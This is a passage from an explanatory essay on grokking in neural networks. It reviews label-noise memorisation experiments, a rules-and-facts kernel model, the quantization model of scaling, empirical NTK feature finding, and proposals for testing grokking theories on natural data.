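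The researchers then looked for the neurons that stored the errors. For each neuron they calculated how far its weights concentrate on one frequency,

Σ sₖ² / (Σ sₖ)²,

where sₖ is the squared strength of frequency k. Putting all the strength on one frequency gives 1, and spreading it evenly over 97 gives 1/97. In the network without weight decay, the neurons fell into a group with high values and a group with low ones. Deleting neurons from the lowest value upwards destroyed the memory of the wrong answers but left test accuracy high. Deleting them from the highest value downwards did the reverse.

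The experiment deleted the neurons rather than just observing them, so it is good evidence that the rule and the exceptions occupied different parts of the network. It also shows that a network can generalise without first discarding memorised answers. Even in the runs with regularisation, training and test accuracy both rose to a high level before training accuracy fell suddenly from 100% to 65% as the network discarded the memorised errors. Accounts in which test accuracy can rise only after memorised answers disappear do not fit this network, although they may fit others.

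Doshi and colleagues could tell the two groups of neurons apart only because they knew that the rule consists of waves. The label errors in their data were also uniformly random. People who label photographs tend to confuse things that look alike, and a network can learn such systematic mistakes as if they were part of the rule.

*The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, *Physical Review X*, November 2026) deals with true exceptions. In one of its examples, a language model should form "jumped" from "jump" by rule but remember that "go" becomes "went".

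In their model, each input x is a list of d random Gaussian numbers. With probability 1 − ε, its label is the sign of w* · x, where w* is a hidden list of weights. With probability ε, the label is a "fact", chosen at random from +1 and −1. The training data don't mark which labels are facts, so they are the same as ordinary data with noisy labels. The difference is in the scoring, which counts errors on the rule for new inputs and errors on the facts for training inputs. A learner that had learned only the rule would get about half the facts right by chance.

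A linear classifier cannot do well on both scores. Kernel methods can, and in the limit of many examples and dimensions only two numbers describe the kernel. One, μ₁, is the strength of its linear part, which picks up the rule. The other, μ⋆, is the strength of its nonlinear part, which provides room for facts. With squared error, the kernel remembers every fact and also reaches the lowest error on the rule that any of these kernels can reach when

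μ₁/μ⋆ = 1 / √(π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1).

This ratio is 1.03 if a tenth of the labels are facts and 0.44 if half are. When the ratio is too high for the data, the kernel needs some regularisation to learn the rule as well as it can, which prevents it from memorising some of the facts. When the ratio is too low, the kernel memorises all the facts but learns the rule less well.

A model can memorize the facts with little loss of accuracy on the rule. When a tenth of the labels are facts and there are about 2.2 examples per dimension, the best kernel has a 20.8% error rate on the rule, compared with 20.1% for the best possible learner. The relative difference grows with more data, because four times as many examples eventually halve the kernel's error but cut the best possible error to a quarter.

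The main lesson for grokking is that the right amount of weight decay depends on how many true exceptions the data contain. On a clean synthetic task, which has no exceptions, a network loses nothing when weight decay removes what it has memorised. But the model describes only the fitted solution, not the course of training, so it cannot predict whether a network learns the rule or the facts first, or how long either takes.

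Farné and colleagues also built a version from CIFAR-10 photographs, in which cats and dogs kept their true labels and 1,228 cars received random ones. They trained networks on all 6,144 images without weight decay, froze the features and refitted the last layer with varying regularisation. With random features, the last layer that did best on new cats and dogs failed to reproduce many of the cars' labels. With the features of a four-layer network, the best last layer still reproduced every car's label.

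That result is encouraging, but the cars make the task easier than it sounds. The picture is enough to distinguish a rule from a fact, whereas nothing in the form of "go" marks it as irregular. Randomly mislabelling some of the cats and dogs, and training the network to remember those labels, would be closer to the natural problem.

*Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* describes the order in which networks learned all ten CIFAR-10 classes when 30% of the labels were changed at random. The largest network learned only the correctly labelled images for the first 100 epochs. It then fitted the wrong labels while its test loss rose, and after about 7,000 epochs the test loss began to fall again. This nearly reverses the order in modular addition, because the network learned the general pattern first and memorised the exceptions later.

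As the largest network fitted the wrong labels, its later layers increasingly separated correctly labelled images from wrongly labelled images of the same class. A middle-sized network separated them about as well but had no late fall in test loss, so separation alone does not explain the late fall in the largest network.

### Many skills at once

Modular addition is one skill, and a network's average accuracy on it is also its accuracy on that skill. Text requires a great many skills. Michaud, Liu and colleagues proposed in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) that a network's abilities come in discrete units, or quanta, each of which the network either has or lacks. It learns the most often used ones first, and the share of examples that need the kth one follows a power law:

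pₖ ∝ k^−(1+α).

A network with the first n skills then has a remaining loss that falls roughly like n^−α.

Suppose there are 1,000 skills, each example needs exactly one of them, and α = 1. Skill k's share of the examples is then pₖ = 0.608/k². If the network masters each skill all at once, after about 61 examples of it, then it masters skill k after about 100k² examples in total, counting repeats.

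| Examples processed | Skills mastered | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 39% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 5.7% |
| 1 million | 100 | 0.54% |
| 100 million | 1,000 | 0% |

Accuracy on each skill jumps from 0% to 100%, but after the tenth skill, no jump changes the overall error by more than about half a percentage point, and the error falls along a smooth curve.

A grokking delay can disappear in the same way. Suppose the network fits its training examples of skill k after 10k² examples, ten times sooner than it generalises on that skill. After 10,000 examples, it has fitted 31 skills and generalised on 10, so the training error is 1.9% and the test error is 5.7%. Between 100 and a million examples, the test error stays two to four times the training error, and both fall steadily. Each of the 1,000 skills groks, but the training and test curves look like those of an ordinary run.

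Michaud and colleagues trained networks on many sparse parity tasks at once, with some tasks more frequent than others. Each task had an abrupt learning curve, but the average was smooth. The evidence from language models is less clear. As models grew, loss fell abruptly on some tokens and gradually on others, and the researchers had to infer the skills by clustering the model's gradients. A smooth loss curve alone therefore can't show whether there were thousands of delays or none.

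Plotting skills separately would settle the matter only if researchers define the skills before looking at when the model learns them. Otherwise the grouping itself can produce the jumps, as it probably did in Li and colleagues' study of OLMoE.

### Looking for features without a known symmetry

The symmetry of modular addition told researchers to look for waves. Nobody has a comparable hint for text, so a method that finds features without one would be valuable. Jennifer Lin tried the empirical neural tangent kernel, which measures how closely a trained network links two inputs:

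K(x, x′) = ∇f(w, x) · ∇f(w, x′).

Here ∇f(w, x) lists how sensitive the output on x is to each weight at the end of training. K is large if a small change to the weights that alters the output on x also alters the output on x′. Calculating K for every pair of inputs gives a matrix whose leading eigenvectors are the patterns across inputs along which the network's outputs change most easily.

Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, applied this to a small network trained on modular addition. A few eigenvalues were much larger than the rest, and their eigenvectors aligned with the Fourier features. The same held for a second toy model with known features. Lin needed the known features only to check the result.

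Part of this carried over to language. Lin (2026) recalls in *Progress Report*, a November post, that some eigenvectors also appeared interpretable in a model with 270 million weights. This result is much weaker than a match with a known answer, because people can often find a meaning in a list of similar examples.

Lin then hoped to use theory to find out whether two observations from modular arithmetic hold more generally: that a gap opens in the eigenvalues after the network has learned the features, and that the eigenvectors turn towards the features during learning. The calculations were again for modular arithmetic, and included a simplified account of Rubin and colleagues' equilibrium theory and a new theory of how training proceeds over time. Lin hopes the gap and the rotation occur in other settings but does not report finding them there, and writes in the post's title of "deprioritizing"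 the method for identifying features.

There is reason to doubt that the gap in eigenvalues would appear on natural data. In modular addition, no frequency is more useful than another, so the eigenvalue of a learned feature is well above the rest. If text has skills whose usefulness declines steadily from common to rare, the eigenvalues may decline steadily too, leaving no natural cutoff for counting features.

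### What an explanation would have to deliver

Researchers need a definition of grokking that works when nobody knows the rule. Held-out accuracy can be measured without knowing the rule, but the usual thresholds fail when labels are imperfect. If 5% of the test labels are wrong, a model that is always right scores 95% and never reaches 99%. The usual thresholds for training accuracy fail too, since the best networks in the corrupted addition experiment ended at 65%. It would be safer to record when training and test performance each reach, for example, 90% of their own best improvement, and to choose any grouping of examples in advance.

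A theory loses support if the delay it explains disappears under a slightly different threshold or appears equally often in random groups. Kumar and colleagues tried different thresholds on a regression task, and *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* compared its split with random ones. Neither check is standard, and the field has no agreed definition of grokking for natural data.

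Nobody appears to have surveyed unmodified training runs, and such a survey should come next. Bertolotti and Cazzola's count of papers is not a substitute. Researchers would train networks on ordinary datasets with the usual initial weights and regularisation, continue far past the usual stopping point, and report every run, whether or not generalisation was delayed. If none of 300 randomly chosen runs showed a delay, the true share of runs with one would probably be below 1%, which would refute any claim that networks always grok. Frequent delays would count against theories that require enlarged initial weights.

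A theory should also predict the length of a delay from quantities measured before it ends. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, have tried this on synthetic tasks. Their law makes the delay proportional to

(1/γ) · ln(V_mem / V_post),

where V_mem and V_post are the squared weight norms at memorisation and after grokking, and γ is the rate at which the norm shrinks per step. In their experiments the first was 7.5 to 28.5 times the second. At a measured γ of 0.00141, that gives about 1,400 to 2,400 steps. When they made the prediction at the moment of memorisation, it was wrong by 34.6% on average over 60 random seeds.

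That forecast is useful but would be hard to repeat on a new collection of photographs. Nobody can measure V_post before the network has grokked, so its value must come from theory or from other runs. All 293 of Truong and colleagues' runs used synthetic tasks. Their proof also assumes that the network is nearly linear in its weights after memorising. The formal condition for this requires a width well above 2,000, but their transformers had a width of 128. The law also cannot be universal, because the weight norm rose while networks trained on digits grokked in the experiments of Golechha and of Prakash and Martin.

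On natural data, Liu and colleagues came nearest to a forecast, with a formula that predicted how the grokking delay on digits changes with weight decay. Any such forecast should have to beat a simple guess, such as the average delay of earlier runs, because otherwise the theory adds no predictive value beyond the record of past delays.

Predictions about interventions are harder to satisfy by accident. To test a suspected cause, a researcher should change it, hold the rest of the set-up fixed, and check whether the delay changes by the predicted amount. Mehendale and Chopra's use of rank caps on synthetic data is a good example to follow, because the test could have counted against low rank as the cause, and it did. Researchers have also shifted the delay on digits by changing weight decay or the optimiser, but those runs used enlarged weights and few images. To test a natural run without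 such modifications, researchers would first need to find one with a clear delay.

Finally, researchers should test rival theories on the same training runs. Stronger weight decay should shorten the delay under some theories and lengthen it under others. More precise arithmetic should help only if rounding errors have stopped the learning, and a smaller output scale should help if the network is slow to leave the lazy regime. A researcher could write down every theory's predictions, then make each change to a copy of one training run, keeping the same images and random starting weights.

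Nobody seems to have run this comparison on natural data. Prakash and Martin compared several measures in one long training run on digits, but those measures were signs of generalisation rather than causes of the delay.
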